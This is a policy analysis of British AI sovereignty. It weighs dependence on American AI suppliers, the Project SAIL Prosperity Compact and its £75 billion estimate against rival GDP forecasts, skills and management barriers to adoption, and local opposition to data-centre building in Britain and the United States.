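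Hardly anyone in Britain proposes owning the whole AI stack. Lord Leong, writing for the government, told the crossbench peer Baroness Kidron that no country could fully replicate the global supply chain. Kendall's speech as technology secretary, *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*, rejected any attempt "to pull up the drawbridge" and defined sovereignty as less over-dependence and more leverage. Saran (2026) perhaps comes closest to arguing for self-sufficiency, concluding in *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition* that Britain cannot rely on its allies and should do more to build a full stack. The practical disagreement is about which parts are worth owning and what to do about the rest.

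The Chatham House paper *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (Varela Sandoval, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) sets out four options for a country in Britain's position. It can specialise in one part of the supply chain, align with one of the two AI superpowers, share sovereignty with other countries, or hedge by using AI from several places. British proposals mostly combine these options, but they differ in which one they rely on most.

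There are two reasons for wanting to own key parts of the chain. The first is to have something to fall back on, which is the purpose of the Turing Institute's model. The second is leverage, which British Progress thinks should be the AI Taskforce's single mission. If other countries need something that only Britain makes, they have a reason not to cut Britain off. The standard example is ASML, the Dutch company that makes the only machines capable of printing the most advanced chips. ASML gave the Netherlands a strong position in negotiations but did not make it independent, and the Dutch government still restricted the company's sales to China under American pressure.

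Britain has no equivalent of ASML in AI. In *Locked in*, published by the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a think tank, on 11 November 2026, Roa Powell, Nayana Prakash and Carsten Jung argue that even ambitious reforms would probably not give Britain control of such a chokepoint on its own. They want it to pool its strengths with other middle-sized powers until the group becomes indispensable. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) had similarly recommended in July that the next prime minister build both national strengths and alliances. But a group can use its leverage only if its members act together. If Washington restricted access for Britain alone, the other members would have to risk their own access to help, and some might not.

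### Several suppliers

The executives' letter and the IPPR paper both include spreading risk among suppliers, which is cheaper than owning more of the chain. How much protection this gives depends on how likely the suppliers are to fail at the same time. If a hospital uses two AI companies, each with a 5% chance of a serious interruption in any year, and the interruptions are independent, the chance of both in the same year is 0.25%. If the usual cause is an order from one government that covers both companies, that chance could be close to 5%, and the second contract would add very little protection.

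The events of summer 2026 look more like the second case. The US government was still restricting Anthropic's leading models when it held back OpenAI's, so for a few days a British customer with contracts for both would have had only older models from each. Protecting against such an interruption requires a supplier under a different government or a model that runs on the customer's own machines. IPPR recognises this when it describes interdependence as spreading reliance beyond the United States. But an organisation that does so must usually accept a weaker model as its backup and keep it ready. One speaker in the Lords debate said President Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to act, which is too little time for a customer to find a replacement.

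### The case for dependence, and the reply

The Tony Blair Institute, the former prime minister's policy organisation, bases its case on what countries could lose by adopting AI slowly. Its January 2026 paper, *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* (Song, Tsukioka and colleagues, 2026), predicts that countries that deploy AI quickly across their economies and institutions will gain a lasting advantage, while those that don't will gradually lose influence at home and abroad. On this view, a government that makes hospitals and businesses wait for a domestic model may protect its formal independence while the country becomes poorer and less influential. In the accompanying press release, *AI isolationism “would be a mistake”* (Tony Blair Institute, 2026), Blair says that countries which deploy AI widely and negotiate well "will not see their sovereignty eroded".

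The paper proposes that governments think in terms of "Control, Steer, Depend", so it does not recommend depending on others for everything. This looks much like the sorting exercise that the Council for Science and Technology wants, but the institute worries most about Britain being late to buy AI, while the council worries most about Britain becoming only a customer. The government shares some of the institute's worry, since Leong writes in the letter that Britain needs the most capable models and must work with the companies that make them.

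The argument is strong on economics but weaker on what happens when the supply stops. The institute published its paper five months before the US order, which exposed a weakness in relying on well-negotiated terms for protection. An export order overrides any commercial contract. A treaty might hold, but Washington would want something in return, and Britain's most obvious contribution, safety testing, did not protect its access in June. According to IPPR, the United States has also asked AI companies to withhold new models from the AI Security Institute.

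Williamson answers the case for dependence by arguing that "both political and commercial pressures" could deprive Britain of AI when it needs it. He says AI is already built into defence, national security, critical infrastructure and healthcare. But he objects only to depending "solely" on systems that Britain can't inspect or control. A government could accept his argument and still buy most of its AI from American companies, as the Tony Blair Institute would like, provided that it kept an alternative running for the services that can't stop.

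The value of that protection remains in dispute. The executives' £20 billion comes to £4 billion a year. Suppose Britain has a one in ten chance each year of losing the leading American models for long enough to do serious damage. As insurance alone, the programme would then be worth its full cost only if it prevented at least £40 billion of damage from such a loss, which is more than 1% of the country's annual output. The interruption in June did far less harm. The signatories could fairly answer that the money would also buy useful data centres and a stronger industry, and that not all of the £20 billion is public money. But the calculation is a reason to start with cheaper measures, such as the council's map and a tested backup for a limited number of critical services.

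Faster AI adoption, which Project SAIL and the Tony Blair Institute both want, would make a reliable fallback more valuable. A firm that uses AI a little can manage without it for three weeks, but one that has reorganised its work around AI may not be able to, particularly if it no longer employs the people who used to do the job.

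## What the blueprint asks for

The Project SAIL taskforce mainly asks for an agreement called the Prosperity Compact. Its report also makes ten recommendations, which Woollacott describes as specific and addressed to the government. A search found no usable copy of the list, so this account covers only the compact and the aims Rigby has set for it.

### The Prosperity Compact

The compact would be between government, business, regions and citizens. Rigby says it would allow Britain to "build the infrastructure we need", give workers the skills to use AI, and secure the country's "digital destiny". In that statement, Rigby does not specify what each party would promise or get in return.

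The AI Growth Zones give some idea of what the compact's terms could be, because they are already a bargain between three of the four parties. Ministers offer help with power, developers invest, and English councils host the data centre in return for extra business rates. Residents are not part of the agreement, but they live with the construction work, and any benefit reaches them indirectly, through local jobs or the council's budget. Citizens are the hardest party to include, and including them may be the compact's main novelty.

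A chief executive can sign for a company and a mayor or council leader for an area, but only the elected government can sign for the citizens of the whole country, and it is already a party. The taskforce could look for a substitute, such as a citizens' assembly or local votes. Trade unions, which have already contributed to similar plans, could speak for people at work. The UK government's *Interim government response to the AI Champions' AI Adoption Plans* reports that unions took part in discussions about AI adoption in particular industries, and cites evidence that adoption is faster and more effective when workers have a say in it.

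Calling an agreement a compact does not make it legally binding. The G20 (2026), the group of large economies, set out objectives for AI that companies and research bodies in its member countries support voluntarily through an "AI Prosperity Compact", which is separate from Project SAIL's similarly named compact. One objective encourages members to share information about their technical workforce and good practice in AI adoption, but a company that shared nothing would face no penalty.

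Project SAIL's compact would bind its parties only if they turned individual promises into something a court can enforce. Ministers could write a council's share of tax into regulations, as they have done with business rates. A developer's promise to train local people could go into a planning obligation, a legal agreement with the council that accompanies planning permission. A general promise by employers to retrain their staff would be much harder to enforce. Citizens' promises, which would presumably include accepting more data centres, would be nearly unenforceable because residents could still object to each planning application.

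### Owners, budgets and dates

Rigby had good reason to insist that the taskforce did not want to produce another strategy document. According to the World Economic Forum's *What does it take to build a competitive sovereign AI ecosystem?* (2026), more than 60 countries have published a national AI strategy, but only a handful have backed theirs with dedicated investment in sovereign compute. A plan for action should at least have a budget, a date and somebody responsible for it.

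The compact's October 2027 deadline is for reaching an agreement, so a government could meet it without training any workers. Rigby's statement gives no budget and names no minister or official to lead the negotiations. Lord Vallance's AI Taskforce is the most obvious candidate to lead them, but it had no announced budget at its launch and cannot make promises on behalf of councils or companies. The other autumn proposals were each more specific on one of these points. The technology executives put a price on their programme, and the Council for Science and Technology asked for a single official to coordinate investment.

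The aims Rigby has set for the compact also overlap heavily with existing policy, which already has public money attached.

| Rigby's aim | Who would have to act | Existing policy | Public money announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Ministers, councils, grid companies, developers | AI Growth Zones, AI Hardware Plan | £1.1 billion for hardware, up to £5 million at first for each zone |
| Workforce skills | Employers, training providers, ministers | Goal of training 10 million workers by 2030 | More than £200 million for firms that adopt AI |
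| "Digital destiny" | Ministers, public-sector buyers | Sovereign AI Fund | Up to £500 million |

The government also has something close to the business side of the compact. It asked a group of "AI Champions" to work out how particular sectors could adopt AI faster, and published their first plans in June 2026. The Cabinet Office's *AI Champions' AI Adoption Plans* (2026) describes the plans as independent, with a "pro-worker approach", and they include recommendations for joint action by industry and government. A national compact could still add something by connecting these plans to decisions about data centres, which other departments make, but it would add little if it only repeated the goal of faster adoption.

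The regional theme is also familiar to ministers. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced a package to bring AI's opportunities to "every postcode" on 24 October, the day after Woollacott's article on the blueprint appeared.

Anything beyond these programmes would need new money from the Treasury, so the compact's supporters would have to win over the Treasury as well as the AI minister to fund it. Kendall (2026), the former technology secretary, wrote in *Prepare or decline* on 30 November that AI had not so far been a top priority for the government. Kendall thought Burnham could change this through the government's 10-year plan and the next Spending Review, in which the Treasury sets departments' budgets.

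The parts of the compact that Rigby has described are closer to a strategy than to a set of "high-impact actions". The ten recommendations may well be more concrete, since a request to government can easily include a department and a sum.

### Suppliers and the meaning of sovereignty

A more basic objection is that companies that sell AI infrastructure, two of them American, are helping to define British sovereignty. That definition could determine who gets public money. For example, the compact could reserve some government contracts for "sovereign" cloud services. Microsoft could bid if "sovereign" meant only that data must stay in Britain, but would struggle to qualify if it meant that no foreign government could demand the data or interrupt the service.

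Suppliers already sell services that roughly fit the first definition. The House of Lords Library notes that Amazon, Microsoft and Google all offer "sovereign" cloud services in Europe, with guarantees about where they will hold customers' data. Few buyers can avoid foreign suppliers by switching to a large rival, because the world's eight biggest cloud companies are all American or Chinese.

Suppliers' research has also influenced official thinking before. Stan (2026), in *UK AI growth figure of £400bn came from a Google report*, reported that Narayan had acknowledged the source of a £400 billion figure for what AI could add to the economy, a report commissioned by Google. The government now expects £120 billion by 2030, less than a third as much. Google is not one of the blueprint's reported backers, and the episode involved a forecast rather than a definition of sovereignty, but it is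 a good reason to check where the taskforce's claims come from.

Pasquali (2026), in *Britain has an AI minister*, argued that Narayan's real test is whether he continues to build lasting capability at home or "subsidises dependency on non-European platforms". The AI Growth Zones show how the second could happen by accident. A discount on electricity for a data centre in Lanarkshire is a subsidy, and if an American company rents the whole building, much of the benefit may go to that company. (Pasquali's line is around Europe, so a French supplier might pass his test while still failing a strictly British one.)

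The best reply is that people with no AI infrastructure to sell have reached a similar definition. ai@cam's definition doesn't require every supplier to be British, and the Council for Science and Technology cares more about influence than ownership. There are also practical reasons for this view. Song and colleagues point out that the most advanced AI needs so much capital, talent and energy that a few developers will probably continue to dominate it. The World Economic Forum also thinks managing the risks of dependence is more effective than building every layer from scratch, although it gets much of its funding from large companies and is less independent than the council.

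This reply defends the looser definition convincingly, but somebody still has to decide how much control is enough for each service. The backers can explain what each level of protection would cost, but they have too much at stake to choose the level. The map of national capabilities that the council recommended would let ministers choose it before the compact negotiations. If they leave the choice to the negotiations, Microsoft and Nscale could help write the standard by which the government later judges their bids.

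## The £75 billion estimate and the skills gap

Project SAIL's main economic argument is that faster AI adoption could bring Britain a £75 billion boost by 2035. A search found no published method for this estimate, and no statement of whether it is the gain in 2035 alone or the total up to then. Woollacott calls it an "economic boost" and Rigby calls it AI's "economic potential", and both phrases could describe either.

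### What £75 billion would mean

If the £75 billion is a yearly gain, the economy in 2035 would be £75 billion larger than it would otherwise have been. If we take UK GDP as roughly £3 trillion a year and ignore inflation, that is 2.5% of current GDP, or a little over £1,000 a person. To get there in the nine years from 2026, the economy would have to grow about 0.27 percentage points faster each year, for example by nearly 1.8% instead of 1.5%.

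If the £75 billion is a total for the nine years, the average gain is £8.3 billion a year, or 0.28% of current GDP. The gain would presumably start small and grow as more firms adopted AI. If it rose by the same amount every year, it would go from £1.7 billion in 2027 to £15 billion in 2035. That would add less than 0.06 percentage points to annual growth, and statisticians often revise annual growth figures by more than that.

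| | If £75 billion is the gain in 2035 | If £75 billion is the nine-year total |
|---|---|---|
| Extra output in 2035 | £75 billion | £15 billion |
| Share of current GDP | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| Extra growth per year | 0.27 points | 0.06 points |
| Extra output over nine years | about £375 billion | £75 billion |

The yearly reading is more likely, because Rigby calls AI "the defining technology of our generation" and wants to mobilise the whole nation for it, which would be out of proportion to 0.06 points of growth. Even so, the claim is fairly modest. An extra 0.27 points a year would be welcome given Britain's recent productivity record, but most people would not notice it from one year to the next.

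### The Learning and Work Institute's £80 billion

More is known about the estimate of up to £80 billion by 2035, which the Learning and Work Institute and the Rigby Foundation published on 22 September 2026. Woollacott (2026), in *AI skills investment could boost the UK economy by £80 billion*, reports that the modelling starts from the central scenario of the Office for Budget Responsibility, the official forecaster, then assumes broader AI adoption by employers and comprehensive AI training for the workforce. On those assumptions, productivity would be around 2.3% higher by 2035, according to Business Quarter's *AI skills gap threatens £80bn productivity prize* (2026).

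The £80 billion is almost certainly the gain in one year. It is 2.3% of about £3.5 trillion, roughly the size of the British economy in 2035, in today's prices, if it grows by 1.7% a year. If productivity rose steadily to produce that annual gain by 2035, the total gain over the nine years would be around £400 billion.

The estimate is also an upper limit. In *Building an AI-ready workforce*, the institute's summary of the report, Grant (2026) describes it as a "net uplift to productivity" of "up to" £80 billion. Business Quarter adds that it is a modelled opportunity that depends on adoption, skills, investment and the wider economy. It also says that firms have to pay for software licences, data preparation and cybersecurity, as well as training, before they see any return.

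A bigger difficulty is that the Learning and Work Institute has described the £80 billion in two inconsistent ways. In Grant's summary, the gain comes from AI, and better skills are a condition for getting it. But the institute headlined its announcement "AI skills investment could add £80 billion to the UK economy", which implies that the whole gain comes from training. If AI would add £50 billion by 2035 with the training that employers already provide, and £80 billion with much more, the extra training would be worth £30 billion. A minister deciding how much to spend on extra training needs that smaller figure.

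The International Monetary Fund (IMF, 2026) modelled something close to this and found that halving regulatory constraints and expanding the supply of AI skills could together increase Britain's output gains from AI by two thirds. If those two changes brought the gain up to £80 billion, it would have been £48 billion without them. Skills alone would account for only part of the £32 billion difference. The IMF's model is not the institute's, so £32 billion is only an illustration, but it suggests that a good part of the £80 billion would come without any new skills policy.

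Woollacott's report that Britain can have the £75 billion if it "acts quickly enough" is also ambiguous. The figure could be everything AI would add, or only the difference between fast and slow adoption.

### Whether the two estimates are related

A search found nothing that links the £75 billion estimate to the £80 billion one. The taskforce and the institute share a chairman, and their estimates are close in size and have the same end date, so the taskforce may well have adapted the institute's model. Chambers, in *AI adoption to unlock £78.1 billion in productivity gains*, reports Microsoft's estimate that AI could add £78 billion by 2035, counting only small and medium-sized businesses. Microsoft backs the blueprint, so its research is another possible source.

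Microsoft's estimate is hard to reconcile with the taskforce's. If smaller firms alone could gain £78 billion, adding large companies and the public sector should bring the national total well above £75 billion. Either one of the estimates is wrong or they measure different things. Accounts of Microsoft's research also differ on the period it covers. Microsoft says that West Yorkshire's economy would gain £4.6 billion by 2035, while City AM's *UK SMEs could ‘unlock £78bn’ by using AI* says that the same £4.6 billion could come in the next five years.

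The taskforce gives no method, so the £80 billion figure doesn't confirm the £75 billion one. Adding the two would probably count many of the same gains twice, because training in AI raises productivity mainly by helping people to use it.

### The £400 billion and other estimates

Both of Rigby's figures are much smaller than the £400 billion by 2030 that the government took from Google's report, which the consultancy Public First produced. Google published the estimate in July 2023. According to Stan, the original claim was that AI could create more than £400 billion in value "under the right conditions". A UK government (2025) research paper on skills quoted it as "up to £400 billion", which makes the figure a maximum rather than a minimum. The same paper named Google's report as the source, nearly a year before Narayan confirmed it to Parliament.

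Computer Weekly reported some of Public First's estimates. Generative AI would save the average worker more than 100 hours a year and free up over £8 billion of public sector productivity, while assistive technology for disabled people at work would add another £30 billion a year. In its statement, Google mentioned the £8 billion right after a saving of 700,000 hours a year for GPs and teachers. The £8 billion must include much more than those hours, which would otherwise be worth over £11,000 each.

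The 100 hours give a rough check on the £400 billion. A typical worker puts in about 1,600 hours a year, so 100 hours is about 6% of working time. If every worker turned all the saved time into extra output, the economy would gain a little under £200 billion a year. That assumption is generous, because some people would go home earlier or spend the time on email. Reaching £400 billion in a single year would also require other large gains from AI, such as new products.

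The government's own estimate of £120 billion is the central figure in a wide range. In a written answer on 26 October 2026 to Ben Spencer, the Conservative shadow AI minister, Narayan said that AI could add £55 billion to £140 billion to the economy in 2030. The government bases the range on work by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, which found that AI adoption could raise Britain's productivity growth by 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points. Narayan called the estimates "hugely uncertain" and did not withdraw the £400 billion figure.

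These are gains for a single year, so they can be compared with the taskforce's figure if that figure is also yearly. The £75 billion is in the lower part of the government's range, and the gain would come five years later. The taskforce may be more cautious than ministers, or it may be counting only the extra gain from acting quickly. Either way, the blueprint's headline number is not exaggerated by the standards of this field.

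The consultancy BCG also gives a figure of £400 billion, but it measures something different. BCG expects broad use of off-the-shelf AI tools to raise productivity by about 0.3 points a year, adding around £400 billion in total over a decade. The taskforce's £75 billion, on the yearly reading, is very close to this, at about £375 billion over nine years, or 0.27 points a year. BCG thinks the total could reach around £1 trillion, or 0.8 points a year, if the industries most exposed to AI also built specialised tools into the way they work.

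The CBI's *AI Skills Report* cites a government analysis whose figure is smaller than the taskforce's but may imply a larger gain. In that analysis, full adoption of AI raises productivity by around 1.5% a year, worth £47 billion annually. This is about one year's growth at that rate, since 1.5% of £3 trillion is £45 billion. If productivity rose by an extra 1.5% every year, the economy would be about £430 billion larger after nine years, nearly six times the taskforce's figure.

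Other estimates for the 2030s are higher still. Public First's *Unlocking the UK's AI Potential*, written for Microsoft, used the language model GPT-4 to judge how far AI could help with different tasks at work, and concluded that AI could make GDP £550 billion larger by 2035. Digital Watch's *Report outlines recommendations for UK to advance in AI* says that an older report for the government put the gain by 2035 at £630 billion. The consultancy Accenture expects £736 billion by 2038, according to Turner's *AI Could Add £736bn to UK GDP by 2038*.

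| Estimate | Amount | Date | Kind of sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project SAIL | £75 billion | 2035 | Unclear, probably one year |
| Learning and Work Institute and Rigby Foundation | Up to £80 billion | 2035 | Almost certainly one year |
| Microsoft, smaller firms only | £78 billion | 2035 | Unclear |
| UK government | £55 billion to £140 billion | 2030 | One year |
| Public First for Google | Over £400 billion | 2030 | Unclear |
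| BCG | £400 billion to about £1 trillion | Over a decade | Total |
| Public First for Microsoft | £550 billion | 2035 | One year |
| Accenture | £736 billion | 2038 | Unclear |

Most of these estimates come from companies that sell AI or advise on it. The differences between them are also far larger than the effect any policy in the blueprint could plausibly have. The £75 billion is a reasonable guess at the potential gain, but it gives little indication of whether a Prosperity Compact would help Britain achieve it.

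### How many organisations use AI

Rigby says 85% of businesses use AI and 18% use it extensively. These figures come from a YouGov survey for the Learning and Work Institute's report, but according to Business Quarter they are shares of respondents, who said whether their organisations used AI and how much.

The difference matters because large organisations employ many people but are few in number. The institute found that 26% of small organisations and 3% of large ones don't use AI, so about 74% and 97% do. The overall figure of 85% is roughly halfway between, so people from larger organisations must have been a large part of the sample. The great majority of British businesses are small, so the share of all businesses that use AI is probably nearer to 74%.

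Rigby and the institute also disagree about extensive use among small firms, which Rigby puts at 13% and Grant and Business Quarter both put at 11%. The 13% is probably a slip, because Rigby also says that large firms, at 25%, are "more than twice as likely" as small ones to use AI extensively, which fits 11% but not 13%.

"Extensive" is also a matter of opinion. A firm where everybody drafts emails with a chatbot might describe its use that way, and so might one that has rebuilt its warehouse around AI. More specific questions give a similar picture, however. The Productivity Institute's *Businesses are investing in AI faster than they can make it pay*, published in October 2026, brings together studies from around the world. In these, 89% of organisations use AI somewhere, but only one in four has changed how people work to get the most from it. Most workers use it for no more than one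 or two hours a week, and only 6% of firms get at least 5% of their profits from it.

Large British companies, at least, don't seem to be behind their European neighbours in adopting AI. Accenture surveyed 800 European companies with revenues above $1 billion and found that 49% of the British ones had scaled up at least one strategic AI project, compared with 43% across Europe. It was more worried about slow uptake among smaller firms. So Rigby is right that use is wide and shallow, but this is common outside Britain too.

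### Whether skills are the main obstacle

There is decent evidence that skills, which Rigby calls the "one major obstacle", matter. City AM cites Federation of Small Businesses data in which 46% of smaller firms say they lack skill or understanding, although 55% say AI could benefit them hugely. The government's AI Champions found skills gaps in many sectors. But they also listed other barriers, including weak leadership and uncertainty about governance, according to techUK's *Chancellor’s AI Adoption Summit and Government’s AI Adoption Package*. The IMF lists skills as one of five conditions, along with infrastructure, finance, regulation and openness to trade.

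For a small firm, a shortage of skills may be a shortage of time and money. UK government research on training found that capacity, cost and awareness hold back smaller businesses more than larger ones. If a company with six employees sends one on a day's course, it loses a sixth of its staff for the day, whereas a bank can spread the cost over thousands of people. The Learning and Work Institute's proposed tax credit for training would help with the cost, but the small firm would still have to cover the absent employee's work.

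The same government research identifies inconsistent use of the term "AI skills" and low basic digital literacy as barriers. Employers and training providers don't always mean the same thing by "AI skills". An office worker who struggles with spreadsheets is unlikely to notice when a chatbot has added up a column wrongly, and a short course on writing prompts won't fix that.

The British Chambers of Commerce asked 29 people from business, politics and universities how Britain could get more from AI, and published their essays as *How the UK can become an AI Adoption Superpower*. Euan Blair, who founded the training company Multiverse, comes closest to Rigby's case when he calls for AI skills in every apprenticeship. Nisreen Ameen of the University of Reading says the problem is capability, not adoption, which could also support Rigby's case, depending on what "capability" includes.

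Several others name different obstacles. Kirstine Dale, chief AI officer at the Met Office, says the real challenge is change. Jason Mashinchi, who runs Cambridge Kinetics, calls adoption "an operations problem", and Kate Hayward of the accounting software company Xero thinks trust has to come first. Stephen Kelly, chief executive of the software company Cirata, is more concerned about demand, and wants British organisations and the government to become more confident buyers of new technology. Ann Francke, who heads the Chartered Management Institute, asks whether the country's leaders are "stuck in analogue mode".

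Some of these diagnoses match what the contributors' organisations provide. Blair's company sells apprenticeships, and Francke's institute awards management qualifications. This overlap is no reason to dismiss any of the diagnoses, but the number of essays supporting each one doesn't show which is right.

The Productivity Institute has better evidence, which points to management. In the studies it reviewed, customer support staff with an AI assistant resolved 14% more queries an hour, with the largest gains among the least experienced. Professionals finished writing and analysis tasks 40% faster and did them better. But the gains shrank at each step from the task to the job, the team, the organisation and the economy. Software developers with AI tools produced more than three times as much code, yet released only 30% more software, because people still had to check, test and launch it.

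The same thing can happen in an office. Suppose a consultant spends ten hours on a client report, four of them writing. If AI cuts the writing time by 40%, it saves 1.6 hours, or 16% of the job. If the consultant's manager only reviews reports on Fridays, the client may still receive the report on the same day as before. More training could make the consultant write even faster, but the client would benefit more if the manager reviewed reports as they came in.

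Bytes Technology Group, a British technology company, commissioned the institute's research. The conclusion that the problem is management and not technology is not the one most expected from research funded by such a company. The institute estimates that closing the gap between what AI could do for businesses and what it does now could add 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points a year to productivity. Over nine years, that would make the economy about £140 billion to £195 billion larger, around twice the taskforce's £75 billion or more.

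The YouGov figures also suggest that a lack of trained staff is not the main thing holding firms back. Large organisations can afford training, specialist teams and consultants, and 97% of them already use AI, but only 25% use it extensively. If training were the main constraint, the firms with the biggest training budgets should have got further. Some may have spent the money badly or not at all, but that would also be a failure of management.

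Rigby's diagnosis holds up better if "skills" includes the ability to reorganise work. The Learning and Work Institute takes this wider view in its report, asking the government to address weak leadership skills as well as technical ones, and BCG likewise puts training alongside new workflows and processes. But these broader skills are harder for a government to supply. Ministers can pay for more short courses, but they can't reorganise a warehouse or a solicitor's office from Whitehall, and they can't tell from course completion figures whether anybody has reorganised their work.

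## Local opposition to data centres and the 12-month deadline

The taskforce based its 12-month deadline on the United States, where opposition to data centres had spread quickly. It wrote that Britain had a "window" of about a year to win public support for a compact before opposition spread there too. *Buckle Up! The Great Data-Centre Revolt Is Coming to the UK* (Buller, 2026) quotes the passage and adds that people from Nvidia and Microsoft contributed to the taskforce's work, so Microsoft seems to have been more than a backer. The taskforce set the deadline before 3 November, when voters in 10 American states decided 41 local measures on data centres.

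The 12-month deadline is right only if British opinion on data centres is following American opinion about a year behind, and if a compact can change the direction of British opinion.

### The scale of the building plans

Data centres use about 2.5% of the UK's electricity, according to Clark and colleagues. The law firm Gowling WLG reports a forecast by the electricity system operator that their consumption could quadruple by 2030. That would equal about a tenth of the UK's current electricity use.

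Britain's existing data centres draw much less power than they could. They use 2.5% of the roughly 300 terawatt-hours of electricity the country consumes each year, or about 7.5 terawatt-hours. Their 2 gigawatts of capacity would use 17.5 terawatt-hours if it ran at full power all year.

Estimates of future building differ by more than a factor of ten, mainly because they count projects at different stages.

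| What the figure counts | Power |
|---|---|
| Data centres now running | about 2 GW |
| Total the government thinks the UK needs by 2030 | about 6 GW |
| Further projects planned by data centre operators | 5.3 GW |
| All further projects planned or announced | nearly 20 GW |
| Data centres waiting for a grid connection | 73 GW |

The 73 GW figure comes from *What's the problem with data centres?* (Spence, 2026), an article for a campaigning academic centre. Spence counts 315 data centres in the queue and notes that Britain's peak demand is only 45 GW. Ofgem, the energy regulator, gives a lower figure of up to 50 GW for around 140 schemes. Both figures are poor guides to what companies will build, since many developers join the queue speculatively.

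The 5.3 GW figure is more useful. It comes from *Inside the reality of Britain's data centre boom*, for which Alexander (2026) compiled a list of sites for the journalism group Watershed Investigations because the government doesn't publish its own data on them. The figure leaves out schemes by estate agents and infrastructure companies, some of which have no operator. If the operators built everything on the list, Britain would have about 7.4 GW, somewhat more than the government wants. Most of the projects have timelines up to 2030.

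The new sites would also be much larger. Of the 154 operating data centres on Alexander's list, 93 are below 10 megawatts and only one, near Cardiff, is above 100. Sites above 100 megawatts make up 7% of today's capacity but 73% of planned capacity. Most people in Britain have never had reason to notice a data centre, but the new ones will be harder to overlook. In Slough, for example, which has a large cluster, data centres use more than six times as much electricity as the town's 167,000 residents, according to Spence.

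The evidence on water is patchier, because consumption depends on how a site gets rid of its heat. Evaporating a litre of water removes about 0.68 kilowatt-hours of heat. A 100-megawatt data centre running at full power and cooled only by evaporation would lose about 3.5 million litres a day, roughly what 25,000 people use at home. One that circulates the same water in a sealed loop needs far less.

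Regulators often don't know how much water a data centre uses. *Powering the Future*, a summary of government policy by the law firm CMS, says the Environment Agency was still "experiencing barriers in gaining information about water consumption", and that the Royal Academy of Engineering wanted the government to make reporting compulsory. Anyone applying for an AI Growth Zone must include a statement from the local water company that supplies are sufficient, but the first zone, at Culham, is in an area officially classed as seriously water-stressed. Lord Vallance, then a minister, told Parliament in August 2025 that the government was working to make water availability a key consideration in planning.

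### Opposition in Britain and Europe

By August 2026, a proposal to build the world's second-largest data centre next to the tiny historic town of Auchtertool in Fife had met "huge" opposition, according to TechRadar's *World’s second-biggest data center proposed in Scotland meets “huge” opposition*. Carbonez (2026) reported in *Britain’s Data Center Boom Meets Growing Resistance* that people in Bideford, Devon, protested on 21 September against an AI data centre that would cover 850 acres (about 3.4 square kilometres). There was also a protest in Edinburgh in November.

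Scotland has the best-organised campaign. Action to Protect Rural Scotland coordinates local groups across the country, according to Alexander (2026), in *'Completely lacking in teeth'*. Developers have planned or announced at least 6 GW of data centre capacity there, three times the combined capacity of all data centres now running in the UK. Kat Jones of the campaign complained that other countries are cracking down on very large data centres while Britain is "rolling out the red carpet".

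Residents' objections vary from place to place. In *The Data Centre Land Grab*, a polemic against the whole programme, Powell (2026) complains that developers cleared ancient oaks from green belt land in North Lanarkshire, and that people in Bridgend had no say over a campus of ten data centres on the site of the old Ford engine plant. The BBC's *Data centres to be expanded across UK as concerns mount* had already reported worries about household energy bills in 2025, and found that planning applications did not include the new sites' energy consumption. Without that figure, residents can hardly judge the effect on the local grid.

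It is unclear how often residents have stopped or delayed a data centre project in Britain. That figure would be better evidence than the number of protests, because a few hundred people can hold a protest almost anywhere, but stopping a project usually takes a decision by a council, a court or a minister.

Campaigners elsewhere in Europe are also organising. On 6 November Hale (2026), in *Europe-wide protests call to 'stop dirty data centers' following mounting opposition*, reported plans for protests across the continent. If the protests grow, the taskforce may have been wrong to focus on American rather than European opposition, because European planning systems and energy prices are closer to Britain's than Ohio's are.

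### The American votes

Voters chose the outcome less favourable to data centres in 40 of the 41 American measures, according to the election reference site Ballotpedia (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). They approved 27 measures that limited or opposed data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped or supported them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a new review requirement. Six earlier local votes in 2026 also went against data centres.

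Most of these votes had practical consequences, and only nine of the 40 results were purely advisory. The 27 measures included five complete bans, twelve partial ones and three six-month moratoriums. In Wilmington, Ohio, voters refused four times to rezone housing land for industrial use, a change that would have allowed data centres there.

Votes on data centres usually happen only where people object to them, so the 41 places are not typical of the United States. But opposition extends beyond them. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) cites an October poll by Bowling Green State University in which 71% of people in Ohio favoured a temporary ban on new data centres. Voters' reasons included demand for water and electricity, the amount of land used, and noise from cooling systems and generators. Most of these would apply equally in Fife.

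Data centres also featured in candidates' campaigns. Sherrod Brown, who won Ohio's Senate seat for the Democrats, called his opponent "the face of data centers". *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reported that the Democrat James Talarico won a Senate seat in Texas after calling for an end to a sales tax exemption for data centres that was projected to cost nearly $3.3 billion. It is hard to know how much this helped either candidate, because Democrats did well almost everywhere that night. The local measures are better evidence because they were only about data centres.

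Ohio, which had 21 of the 41 measures, has more than 200 data centres. The UK has about 220, for nearly six times the population. Many Ohioans therefore already lived near data centres when they voted, whereas most British voters would be judging a plan. This could mean Britain has more than a year before opinion hardens. It could also mean opinion will harden when the big sites open, regardless of any compact signed by then.

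### What planning law allows

British residents can object to a planning application, but they have no equivalent of the American ballot measure to force a binding vote on it. Councillors can refuse permission only for planning reasons, and the developer can appeal against a refusal.

The government also proposes to let developers of the largest data centres bypass local councils. In October 2026 it published a draft National Policy Statement under which data centres above 100 megawatts would qualify for the planning system for nationally significant infrastructure. According to Alexander, a minister would then decide each case, starting from a presumption in favour of consent. The route is optional, but a developer facing a hostile council would have good reason to take it. If every eligible project did, ministers would decide on about 3.9 GW of the 5.3 GW in the operators' plans.

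The American votes are a good guide to what people dislike about data centres, but of little use for judging what people in England can do about them. Grove City in Ohio can now require a local vote on any development that uses more than 20 megawatts, a power that a town in Devon doesn't have.

Developers in England are safer from local opposition than those in Ohio, so there is less need to win consent within a year. But people who can't stop a data centre locally may turn on the government that approved it. If the government gave in, it could pause building across England with one change of policy, whereas an American town's ban affects only that town.

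The new planning rules apply only in England, so they do not cover Auchtertool, the Lanarkshire zone or either Welsh zone. Some of these are places where the UK government has promised the most, but it has the least control over planning there.

### Who gets to see ministers

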